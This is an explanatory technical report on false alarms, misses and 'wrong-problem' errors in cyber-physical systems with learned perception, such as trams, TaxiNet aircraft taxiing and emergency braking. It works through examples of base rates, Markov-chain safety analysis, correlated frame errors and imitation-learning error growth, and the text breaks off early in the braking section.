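# Type I, type II and type III errors in cyber-physical systems with learned components

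## The three kinds of error and the loop they enter

A cyber-physical system joins software to a physical process. Sensors measure the process, a program interprets the measurements, and brakes, valves, motors or switches act on the result. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) lists surgical robots, self-driving cars and the smart grid as examples. In many newer systems, part of the program is a learned classifier, which assigns each input to a class, such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle". Engineers fit the classifier to data instead of writing its rules by hand.

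The three error types come from statistics. A type I error is a false alarm, in which the system reports a hazard that is not there. A type II error is a miss, in which the system does not report a hazard that is there. The type III error is less familiar and the literature disagrees about its definition, but in the sense that matters most for engineering, the system gives the right answer to the wrong problem. Jacobs (2018) applied all three to cyber-physical systems in *Safety through Machine Learning Applications*, a master's thesis at Delft.

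The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system turns the classifier's output into physical action. A false alarm in a spam filter makes somebody miss an e-mail, but one in a braking system can throw standing passengers to the floor.

### From sensor to process and back

A driverless tram with a forward-facing camera illustrates the loop (the figures are invented but typical). The camera is the sensor and takes 20 images a second. The classifier turns each image into a probability that something is blocking the track. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the controller sends a braking command. The brakes are the actuator, and they change the process, which here is the tram's motion. The camera then takes its next image from further back than it would have without braking, and that image goes into the classifier.

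This last step makes the tram a closed loop, because the system's action changes its own next input. A test on stored images has no such loop, since image 501 stays the same however the classifier labels image 500. At 10 metres a second, the tram travels half a metre between images, and with a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared it needs about 33 metres to stop. If the classifier misses an obstacle for ten images in a row, the tram travels another 5 metres. The obstacle is then larger in the image and probably easier to recognise, but the tram has less room to stop. A false alarm also affects later inputs. If a shadow triggers the brakes, the tram slows down and spends longer in front of the same shadow.

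Errors in successive images are also not independent. Ten images of one grey van in the same fog are almost the same input, so a classifier that misses the van in the first image will probably miss it in the rest. If the classifier missed 1% of obstacle images and its errors were independent, the probability of ten misses in a row would be only 10⁻²⁰. The miss rate per image is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate per obstacle.

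The tram's classifier is a controller, because its output reaches the brakes with no person in between. A false alarm from a controller is therefore already a physical event. Other classifiers are only monitors. They put a warning on an operator's screen or a line in a log, and the process continues unchanged until someone acts. A monitor's false alarm first takes up the operator's attention. It has a physical effect only if the operator acts on it, or if repeated false alarms lead the operator to ignore a real one. A monitor's miss leaves the process as it would have been with no monitor, unless people had stopped checking because they had one. A monitor that can trip a breaker or close a valve by itself counts as a controller here.

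### False alarms and misses as rates

The numbering comes from the theory of hypothesis testing, which the statisticians Neyman and Pearson (1928) began to set out in the late 1920s. A test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the tester keeps until the data give reason to drop it. A type I error drops a true null and a type II error keeps a false one. Take "no hazard" as the null, and the two errors have these rates:

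type I rate = P(alarm | no hazard)

type II rate = P(no alarm | hazard)

The vertical bar means "given that". The type I rate is the fraction of situations without a hazard that the classifier gets wrong, and the type II rate is the fraction of situations with a hazard that it gets wrong.

If the null hypothesis is reversed, the type I and type II labels swap. A cautious engineer may well prefer to treat a track as blocked until the evidence shows that it is clear. Missing an obstacle then means rejecting a true null, which is a type I error, although the resulting collision is the same. Writers easily mix up the two conventions. In a passage on climate science, Jacobs equates type I errors with overestimates and then, a few lines later, gives an underestimate of sea-level rise as an example of one. In this report the null is always "no hazard", so a type I error is always a false alarm.

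The convention must also cover alarms that are correct but come too late. If the classifier recognises the van when 20 metres remain and the tram needs 33 to stop, the controller can only make the collision less severe. The classifier's failures to recognise the van in earlier images count as type II errors.

### Why most alarms for a rare hazard are false

An operator facing an alarm wants to know something that neither rate gives, namely how likely it is that this alarm is real. The share of alarms that are real is the precision, and it depends on the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs among all the situations that the classifier judges. Write π for the base rate, s for the share of hazards that the classifier catches (one minus the type II rate) and f for the type I rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

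precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the real alarms and the denominator is all alarms. Suppose that a hazard is present in 1 of 100,000 decisions, that the classifier catches 99% of hazards and that it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other cases. Ten million decisions then give the following confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
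|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazard | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No hazard | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Of the 10,099 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1 in 100. The tram's camera takes 20 images a second, so the classifier would make 72,000 decisions an hour and produce roughly 72 false alarms.

Even a perfect catch rate would raise the precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. To make half the alarms real, the engineers would have to cut the type I rate about a hundredfold, to the base rate of 1 in 100,000. Overall accuracy can mislead badly. The classifier in the table is right 99.9% of the time, but a device that never raises an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time.

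People use "false positive rate" for both the type I rate and the share of alarms that are false, so the two are easy to confuse. Jacobs gives an example in which a target occurs once in a million cases and a detector is right 99% of the time on targets and non-targets alike. One alarm in 10,102 is real. He then gives the detector's false positive rate as 99.99%, but that is the share of alarms that are false. The false positive rate as defined above is 1%.

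### When acting is worth it

A classifier whose alarms are 99% false may still be worth obeying. It depends on what the two errors cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that one should predict whichever class has the lowest expected cost given the input. Let p be the probability of a hazard given the current reading, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the action is wasted when there is no hazard. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

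p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm, the system should act on any probability above 1 in 1,000. (Stopping for a real van also costs something. In that case C_FN stands for the extra cost of hitting it over stopping for it.)

For the alarms in the table as a group, this means that obeying them is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 101 times as bad as a false alarm, because there are 101 false alarms for each real one. The tram seems to meet that condition easily, since a miss can cause a death and a false alarm causes a jolt. A monitor whose every alarm takes an engineer half a day to investigate may not meet it, so whether low precision is a defect depends on how bad each kind of error is.

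Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the problem of minimising expected loss depends only on one ratio, which is the base rate of one class times the loss from misclassifying it, divided by the same product for the other class. If a hazard becomes ten times rarer but missing it causes ten times the loss, the best classifier stays practically the same.

The rule requires the probability of a hazard in service, but a classifier's score often differs from that probability. Because hazards are scarce, engineers commonly train on data in which they are far more frequent than in reality. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of hazards and non-hazards, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 decisions in service, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1%. If an engineer puts the raw score into the rule, the system will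 brake far too often. Elkan proves a theorem for two-class problems on how to adjust the proportion of negative examples in the training set so that the resulting decisions suit the costs.

The costs in the formula are hard to estimate. A hard stop does little harm on an empty street but is dangerous with a bus close behind, so C_FP changes from one second to the next. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider the outcomes of a typical cyber-physical system too numerous to list, let alone to assign costs to. The probability can be just as uncertain. Neyman and Pearson warned in 1928 that the "probability" of a hypothesis may not reduce to a single number, even where confidence in it clearly rises or falls. Varshney and Alemzadeh define risk as the expected cost when the distribution of outcomes is known, and epistemic uncertainty as not knowing that distribution. A classifier faces epistemic uncertainty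 in a region with no training examples, where an input's distance from the decision boundary, the usual measure of the classifier's confidence, means very little.

One response is abstention, or the reject option, in which the classifier declines to decide and hands the case to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that this works only where there is time for it. When a decision must be made within milliseconds, the system needs a fallback like a dead man's switch, which halts operations in a reasonable way. Whether a halt is reasonable depends on the physical process, since a tram can stop on most stretches of track but an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

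### The error of the third kind

All of this assumes that "hazard" means the right thing. The term "type III error" has several definitions with little in common, and one of them concerns this assumption.

In 1947 the statistician Florence Nightingale David wondered, half-jokingly, whether critics might accuse her of an error "of the third kind", that of choosing a test to suit the sample. Mosteller (1948), in *A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population*, used the phrase more seriously, to mean correctly rejecting the null hypothesis for the wrong reason. His test is meant to detect whether one of several populations has slipped to the right of the others. The tester picks the sample with the largest observation and counts how many of its observations exceed everything in the other samples. If one population has slipped but the sample that stands out happens to come from another,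 the tester correctly rejects the hypothesis that all the populations are the same but identifies the wrong one as having slipped.

Henry Kaiser narrowed this to a mistake of direction in a 1960 paper, which some later accounts date to 1966. Wuensch (2005), in *Controlling Type III Errors*, describes the standard case, in which the true value is above the null value but the sample falls so far below it that the researcher rejects the null and concludes that the true value is lower. Some statisticians now call this a type S error, for "sign". Computer science papers still use "type III error" in this sense. *AdaStop* (2023), on comparing reinforcement-learning agents, calls the error often negligible. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) measured it for comparisons between search systems. With 50 test topics and a small true difference, 0.69% of comparisons gave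 a significant result in the wrong direction. Only 9.47% of comparisons were significant at all, so the error made up about 7.3% of significant results, and was again much more common among positive decisions than among all decisions.

The most useful definition of a type III error for engineers comes from Kimball (1957), *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, which describes it as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Most of Kimball's cases came from his own experience. In one, an engineer brought a statistician 19 particle sizes, said his method could not detect anything below 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from such a truncated sample. The statistician, who was busy, gave him a reprint on truncated normal distributions. The reprint answered the engineer's question correctly, but the 19 sizes were fixed points, determined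 by how long he had let particles settle in a liquid, and not a sample. The percentage of particles larger than each size was the random quantity, and it required a different method. The mistake was discovered only because one of the engineer's intermediate results fell outside the printed table.

In another of Kimball's cases, which could have come from a sensor laboratory, a geneticist was comparing mutations caused by neutrons with those caused by gamma rays. His neutron beam contained about 7% gamma radiation, so he reduced the recorded neutron dose by 7% and gave the statistician the "corrected" figures. The statistician fitted his lines correctly, but to doses that excluded the gamma radiation and mutation counts that still included its effect.

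Kimball blamed poor communication between the statistician and the client. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, which uses the term in his sense, puts more of the blame on statisticians who replace the researcher's question with a mathematically easier one. The same swap is easy to make with learned classifiers, because someone has to label the training examples, and "is there an object between the rails in this image?" is much easier to label than "will this tram hurt someone in the next four seconds?"

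Management theorists adopted Kimball's version and broadened it. In *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) defined the error as the probability of having solved a problem other than the one that needed solving. This probability can't be estimated the way a type II rate can. An engineer can estimate a type II rate by collecting hazards and counting the misses, but nobody has a comparable set of right problems to sample from. *Management of Type III Error in Problem Identification* uses the plainer wording "solving the wrong problem" and focuses on finding the sources of the error and strategies against it.

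*Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference* (Davidov, 2026) gives "type III error" another meaning, rejecting the null when neither the null nor the alternative is true. Suppose a test allows only two possibilities, that a treatment changes nothing or that it improves some outcomes and harms none. If the treatment improves one outcome and worsens the others, the test may still reject "no change" and lead the researcher to report an improvement. Davidov adds a preliminary test of whether the data fit either hypothesis, and if they do not, the researcher has to revisit the assumptions.

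None of these meanings is generally accepted, and recent papers still use the term in incompatible ways. This report uses Kimball's. Kaiser's error cannot occur in a detector with only two answers, "hazard" and "no hazard", because there is no separate direction to get wrong. Mosteller's can occur, for example when the tram brakes for a shadow and happens to spare a pedestrian the classifier had missed, but nobody is hurt on that occasion. Davidov's comes close to Kimball's, since an input that fits none of the available classes often means that the designers chose the wrong classes.

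### A test for the wrong problem

Kimball's definition is clear enough in consulting, where the client can come back and explain what he really wanted. It is harder to apply after an accident. The working test from here on is whether the harm would still have occurred if the classifier had done its specified task perfectly. This test does not come from any of the authors above.

Suppose the tram's classifier has the task of detecting objects between the rails. If a van is standing there and the classifier outputs "no obstacle", the tram hits it. A perfect classifier would have prevented the collision, so this is a type II error. Now suppose a child runs from the pavement towards the track. The space between the rails is empty in every image until the last, and the classifier correctly outputs "no obstacle" each time. Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented this collision. The designers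 made a type III error by specifying a detector for objects already on the track, although they needed to know what would be there when the tram arrived.

Harm that would have occurred even with a perfect classifier is not always the result of a type III error. If the brakes fail, for example, the designers may still have solved the right problem. For a type III error, there must also be another task that the designers could have set and that would have prevented the harm. The classification also depends on how one reads the specification. Nearly every accident counts as a miss if the task is "detect all dangers", while a great many count as type III errors if it is "reproduce the labels in the training set". The fair reading is the task that the designers wrote down or, failing that, the one that their classes and labels imply. An accident can also involve errors in both the classifier and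 the task.

The test classifies some cases differently from Jacobs, who counts overfitting as a type III error. An overfitted model performs well on its training data and badly on new data, and in his view the problem it has solved, fitting the training set, is the wrong one. But the task was to classify new inputs, and a classifier that did so perfectly would not have caused the harm. The test therefore counts an overfitted model's failures as ordinary false alarms and misses. His other example is a type III error under the test, because a projection of sea-level rise that omits part of the melting of land ice will be too low however well the modellers calculate.

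A type III error does not appear in a confusion matrix. Engineers fill in the matrix by comparing the classifier's outputs with the labels for the specified task, so if the task is wrong, the labels are wrong too. The images of the child on the pavement would all be counted among the 9,989,900 true negatives in the bottom right-hand cell. Kimball observed that people hear about type III errors only when somebody later corrects them, and he supposed that there were many more. In a physical system, an accident can expose a type III error, so the known cases are skewed towards errors that hurt someone.

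## An aircraft steered by a neural network on the ground

Engineers can calculate how false alarms and misses will affect a machine before an accident happens, if they know how often the classifier makes each error and how the machine responds to each output. This calculation suits an experimental system that Boeing is developing to steer aircraft along airport taxiways. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses the picture to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and that line). A controller steers according to these estimates, so the system is a closed loop, like the driverless tram.

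In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated how likely this loop is to take the aircraft beyond either of two limits set by their industrial partner. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line to remain on the taxiway, and it must not turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be difficult to manoeuvre.

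### From counted errors to a chance of leaving the taxiway

Nobody has a usable equation for how the camera and the network behave together, because the network has 24 layers and pictures taken from the same spot differ with light and weather. The researchers therefore replaced both with a table of probabilities that shows, for each true state of the aircraft, how often the network reports each possible state.

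A table needs a finite number of states, so they divided the 16 metres of permitted width into five classes (far left, left, centre, right and far right), each 3.2 metres wide. They divided the heading into left, straight and right, with the boundaries at about 12 degrees on either side. Then they ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the true state. This is the confusion matrix for the heading:

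| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each entry by its row total gives the probabilities. The network classifies a straight heading correctly with probability 0.675, as left with probability 0.304 and as right with probability 0.021. If "no heading error" is the null hypothesis, the type I rate is 32.5%. The type II rate is 4.3% for an aircraft heading left and 37.7% for one heading right. The network also classifies 10.7% of right headings as left. This is Kaiser's mistake of direction, which can occur because the classifier has three possible answers instead of two.

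The position matrix is also uneven. The network recognises a centred aircraft with probability 0.842, one on the right with 0.658, one on the left with 0.368, one on the far right with 0.356 and one on the far left with 0.254. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the higher probability at the centre to the training, which mainly used runs along the centre line.

The other two parts of the loop are simple rules. The controller steers straight if the estimates are "centre" and "straight", right if they are "centre" and "left", and so on for each combination. In the model of the aircraft's motion, a turn from a straight heading changes the heading by one class and moves the aircraft one class sideways. If the aircraft is heading right and turns right again, it exceeds the 35-degree limit.

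Together these parts form a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of each move depends only on the current state. Write α(s, e) for the probability that the network reports the estimate e when the true state is s. Then

P(s → s′) = the sum of α(s, e) over all estimates e for which the controller's action takes the aircraft from s to s′

The published entries are enough to work out the first few steps by hand. An aircraft that is centred and heading straight should continue straight, and does so with probability 0.61. It turns left unnecessarily with probability 0.12 and right unnecessarily with probability 0.27, mostly because the network often classifies a straight heading as left.

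After an unnecessary right turn, the aircraft is right of the centre line and heading right. The controller turns it back with probability 0.76. It goes straight with probability 0.20, and the aircraft drifts to the far right. It turns right again with probability 0.037, and the aircraft breaks the heading limit. The chance of breaking that limit within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%. Leaving the taxiway takes at least three steps, most likely a right turn followed by two steps straight ahead. The probability of leaving it by the third step is 0.9%. Including the chance of a heading failure on the third step, the probability that the aircraft has broken one of the limits by then is 2.6%.

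For longer runs, the researchers used PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities over all possible paths. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop for a horizon of 30. The network's size does not affect the calculation, because the table has the same number of entries however many parameters the network has.

These probabilities describe a coarse model and are not failure rates for Boeing's aircraft. A turn in the model changes the heading by a whole class, or about 23 degrees, whereas a real controller can make small corrections. The entries are also estimates from a limited sample, in which only 398 images show an aircraft at the far left. The network never reported a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers used a second program to compute confidence intervals for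 the failure probabilities, but it could not get beyond a horizon of 4 within two hours, even after they had removed the moves that never occurred in the data.

### Rejecting doubtful images

The same study tested a form of abstention. From a separate set of 5,554 images, the researchers extracted rules that link the activity of certain neurons to large errors (more than 1 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading). One rule applied to 755 images, and the network had made a large error on all of them. When an image matches a selected rule, the system discards the image and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts, which could mean slowing down or calling an operator.

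The rules rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. On the rest, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62.4% to 65.8% for position, although recognition of an aircraft right of the centre line fell from 0.658 to 0.628. The system as a whole still became safer, by more than a designer would expect from average accuracy alone. The rate at which the network reports a right heading as left fell from 0.107 to 0.048. That error causes most of the second, dangerous right turns, so the calculated chance of breaking the heading limit within two steps fell from 0.98% to 0.43%.

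Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of aborting was very small and took this as a sign that the mechanism works well. Each image fails the check with probability 0.179, so ten independent images would all fail about once in 30 million attempts. But as on the tram, successive images are not independent. If low sun or a dirty lens causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine too. In the extreme case, where all ten images pass or fail together, the system would abort 17.9% of the time.

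### Requirements about a whole approach

The two limits for the aircraft apply to single states. Other requirements concern the order of events, such as that a car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is there and must not stop before reaching the crossing. Engineers can write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, showed how to use a confusion matrix to calculate the probability that a system satisfies such a requirement. They too build a Markov chain, in which the probability of each move is the sum of the probabilities of all classifications that lead the controller to make it.

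In the example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells towards a stretch of pavement beside cell 57. The pavement holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must not stop earlier in either case. It can change its speed by only one cell per step. When there is a pedestrian, the classifier reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, an object with probability 2/15 and an empty pavement with probability 3/15.

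Suppose the car starts at a speed of ten cells per step. To stop in cell 56 it must slow down at every step, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 is 55, exactly the distance it has. For the first nine steps "object" is as good as "pedestrian", since the controller slows down for both. At the tenth step only "pedestrian" will do, because the controller otherwise keeps the car rolling at a speed of one. The probability of stopping is

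(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

(The paper prints 0.895, with the decimal point in the wrong place.) A classifier that is right about pedestrians two times out of three would stop this car correctly in only 9% of approaches. From a lower speed, the car has more time steps than it needs to stop, so if the classifier wrongly reports "empty" in one frame, the car can still slow down in the next. More camera frames make the car safer only if it can still stop after the classifier misses the pedestrian in some of them.

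Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between precision and recall, the share of hazards that the classifier catches. High recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to break the rule against stopping for an object or an empty pavement. No classifier they compared was best for all the requirements. The method gives a separate probability for each true state of the pavement. An engineer needs the base rate to combine these into one figure for the whole system, just as they need it to calculate precision.

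### When errors repeat from frame to frame

The Markov chains allow for one kind of dependence between errors. If an error moves the aircraft to the far left, the next error rate is the one for that position. But while the aircraft stays in the same state, the model draws a new image at random at each step. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that their test images are independent samples, and Badithela and colleagues likewise multiply the probabilities for successive frames.

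A simple case shows how much depends on this. A car travels at 20 metres a second and its camera takes 10 frames a second. In each frame, the classifier misses an obstacle with probability 10% and raises a false alarm with probability 0.01%. (These figures are invented.) One possible rule is to brake on any detection. Another is to brake only after five detections in a row. Over five frames, the two rules compare as follows:

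| | Any detection | Five in a row |
|---|---:|---:|
| No braking for a real obstacle, independent errors | 0.001% | 41% |
| No braking for a real obstacle, identical errors | 10% | 10% |
| Braking for no obstacle, independent errors | 0.05% | 10⁻¹⁸% |
| Braking for no obstacle, identical errors | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Shortest delay after the first frame | 0 s | 0.4 s |
| Distance covered in that time | 0 m | 8 m |

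If the errors are independent, the chance that the classifier misses the obstacle in all five frames is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the errors are identical, so that the classifier misses it in either all five frames or none, the chance is 1 in 10.

If the errors are independent, choosing between the rules means trading false alarms against delay. Braking on any detection produces about 3.6 false alarms per hour of driving on a clear road. Waiting for five detections in a row removes almost all of them, but takes 6.9 frames on average, by which time the car has travelled about 12 metres since the first frame. A compromise that requires three detections in five frames would miss 0.9% of obstacles in that window, with almost no false alarms and a minimum delay of 0.2 seconds.

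If the classifier makes the same error in all five frames, waiting doesn't help. Both rules brake for the same shadows and miss the same obstacles, but the rule that waits brakes 0.4 seconds later. A car travelling at 20 metres a second needs 33 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. In 0.4 seconds it travels 8 metres, so if the obstacle is exactly 33 metres away at the first frame, the delay means that the car hits it at almost 10 metres a second. Before the fatal crash in Tempe in 2018, Uber had built a delay of this kind into its test car to deal with false alarms.

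Real errors lie somewhere in between, but even partial dependence can greatly change the result. Suppose that the classifier never recognises 5% of obstacles and misses the others independently in 5.3% of frames. The miss rate per frame is still 10%, and the confusion matrix looks the same, but the chance of missing all five frames is now 5%, which is 5,000 times the value for independent errors. Because the matrix counts frames without regard to their order, engineers need to test the classifier on recorded sequences and count the obstacles it misses in every frame.

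Poor light is an obvious reason for repeated errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was centred and heading straight, the network reported this correctly 499 times and reported "centred and heading left" 621 times. In bright images, the corresponding counts were 964 and 44.

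They built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light. A "scenario" in their method is a fixed number of steps under one condition, here 20. They summarise each scenario in a matrix A, which gives the probabilities of ending in each permitted state, and a vector b, which gives the probability of failure from each starting state. For one scenario followed by another, the failure probabilities are

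b₁ + A₁b₂

The first term covers failures in the first scenario. The second covers aircraft that survive it and then fail, starting from wherever the first scenario left them. The researchers calculated the worst case for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| Light over 40 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---:|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
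| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random for each step | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to the earlier method, which uses one confusion matrix for all the images. It models an airport where the light can switch between day and night from one camera frame to the next. Its figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for the dark. Watson and colleagues advise taking such figures "with a grain of salt" because the models are so coarse, but the gap between light and dark is large enough to matter.

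The same averaging can hide differences unrelated to light. The paper's other example is a simulated model racing car that senses the walls of a track with a laser scanner. With a good start, its worst-case probability of failure was 33.8% over four left-hand bends and 6.9% over four right-hand ones, so a single figure for all bends would not describe either direction accurately.

Nobody knows in advance how the light will change, so the researchers also derived a bound for unknown sequences. The bound requires a condition on the aircraft's starting state that holds again at the end of every scenario, as long as no failure has occurred. If each scenario starting under that condition fails with probability at most ε, a sequence of k scenarios fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light they proved this with ε = 0.01, so the probability of failure over ten scenarios is at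 most 9.6%. For bright and dark in any order they used ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 67% after three scenarios. The true probability may be well below the bound.

### Keeping perception errors within safe limits

A different approach is to ask how wrong the perception may be before the controller does something unsafe. A perception contract sets this limit by listing the outputs that the perception may produce for each true state. The real perception must always stay within the listed outputs, which is called conformance, and every listed output must lead the controller to an action that keeps the system safe. If both conditions hold, the errors need not be independent, because even an unbroken series of the worst permitted errors is harmless.

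The contract starts from the true state, which is not available to a moving car. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use it backwards. Their system infers from the perception output the set of true states that could have produced it. It then picks the most dangerous of these and steers and brakes as if the car were in that state. For illustration, suppose the camera reports a car 30 metres ahead, and such a report can occur at any true distance from 22 to 35 metres. The controller then acts as if the distance were 22 metres. Miao, Darir and Mitra prove that this preserves safety if the contract covers the true state, the car has a safe controller for perfect perception, and an action that is safe in the most dangerous state is also safe in the others.

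The method was tested on simulated cruise control, in which a car follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 cases. All 54 ended safely with perfect perception. With two standard neural networks for detecting vehicles and lanes, only the nine cases in clear weather ended safely, and the other 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. By the test in the previous section, these 45 were not type III errors, because perfect perception would have prevented them.

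The correction made 33 of the 45 cases safe, and the journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. It did not make the car crawl or keep stopping, which are the usual objections to assuming the worst. The other 12 cases remained unsafe because the true state lay outside the inferred set. The researchers trained another neural network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and camera estimates to predict the sets, rather than deriving them mathematically. On new data, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

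This shortfall weakens the guarantee, because safety again depends on how often a learned component is wrong and whether its errors cluster. If every uncovered reading caused a failure and the readings were independent, a run of 50 readings would end safely only 1% of the time. Far more runs ended safely, so uncovered readings must often have been harmless, clustered, or both. The controller also mattered, since nine of the 12 failures occurred with the same steering controller and none with the simplest of the three, although all three received estimates from the same perception networks.

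### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

TaxiNet only estimates the aircraft's state, and an ordinary rule steers the aircraft. In other systems the network chooses the action itself. Engineers often train such a network by imitation learning, in which it learns to reproduce what an expert, such as a human driver, did in each recorded situation. Good drivers rarely get into bad situations, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of them.

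Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how a learned controller's errors compound. Standard machine learning assumes that the inputs in service come from the same distribution as those in training. A learned controller in a closed loop violates this assumption. A small steering error moves the car slightly off the expert's path, where the view is less familiar. This makes another error more likely, and the car moves further away.

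They showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, gives the bound as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, π is the learned controller, π* is the expert, T is the number of steps and ε is the learned controller's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. If each step has a cost of at most 1, the T² term arises because an error at the first step can spoil all T steps, an error at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. Multiplying the sum of these by ε gives ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is roughly T²ε/2 and within the bound.

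If a controller acts ten times a second and makes an error in 0.1% of steps on the expert's data, one minute of operation, or 600 steps, would contain 0.6 bad steps on average, provided each error spoiled only its own step. The bound allows up to 360. A system that returns to its path by itself will do much better than this upper limit, but a low error rate on recorded data does not rule out a bad result when the controller is steering.

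TaxiNet shows the same pattern, although it did not learn by imitation. A mistake at the centre can lead to further mistakes that carry the aircraft to the far left, where the network outputs "centre" more often than "far left".

The bound by Ross and Bagnell suits tasks with discrete choices, such as moves in a board game, where one can count how often the learner chooses exactly what the expert chose. Steering angles and motor forces are continuous, so a controller that steers 2.01 degrees when the expert steered 2.00 counts as wrong, and such small differences may occur at every step. The error rate ε is then 1 and the bound is useless. One can instead measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's, but small distances can have much worse consequences than the quadratic bound suggests.

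Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Doubling a task from 100 to 200 steps makes a quadratic bound four times as large, but if an error grows by 10% a step, the same doubling makes the final error nearly 14,000 times as large. The theorem is surprising because it covers systems that look safe. The expert acts smoothly and predictably, and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast with or without the expert in control.

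The proof uses two physical systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings are not enough to determine which system the learner has been given. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate the expert. Any smooth controller that imitates the expert well on the recorded data makes one of the systems unstable, and small errors then grow exponentially.

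The researchers also ran an experiment on a system built to be difficult in this way. Ordinary imitation accumulated large errors. Applying no control, or random control, was worse at the start but better in the long run than every learned controller they tried, because the system settled by itself when the controller did not disturb it.

This is a worst-case result, and it does not mean that every learned steering system will diverge. It applies when the learner does not know the physics, cannot practise or consult the expert after the recordings end, and produces a smooth controller whose randomness, if any, does not depend on the state. Some methods already common in robotics fall outside these conditions. One is action chunking, in which the controller carries out several actions before reading the sensors again. In the experiment, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the accumulated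 error, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by a more complicated random process. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the physical system may be unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error in every case.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation accumulates limited error if the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings cover a sufficiently wide spread of states. Ross and Bagnell's algorithms instead hand control gradually from the expert to the learned controller over several rounds of training, so that the training data come to include the situations that the learner's own mistakes produce. This gave better guarantees, and better results in two video games, a kart race and Mario Bros. Mistakes in a video game are harmless, but a learner steering an aircraft on a taxiway would have to make most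 of them in a simulator.

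## Emergency braking when nothing is in the way

A single false alarm from a car's automatic emergency braking can cause harm, whereas a single wrong estimate on the taxiway does little harm unless more errors follow. The car slows sharply on an open road, and the driver behind has to react to braking they had no reason to expect.

FMVSS 127, the US braking standard for cars and light trucks, defines automatic emergency braking as a system that detects an imminent collision with something in or near the vehicle's path and applies the brakes by itself (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). In this report, the system is a controller because nobody has to approve its decision.

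### From an echo to the brakes

Many systems combine a radar with a camera. The radar uses radio echoes to measure how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. A learned classifier identifies vehicles and pedestrians in the camera's images. The software then predicts the car's path and calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. The system warns the driver if that time gets too short and brakes if it gets shorter still.

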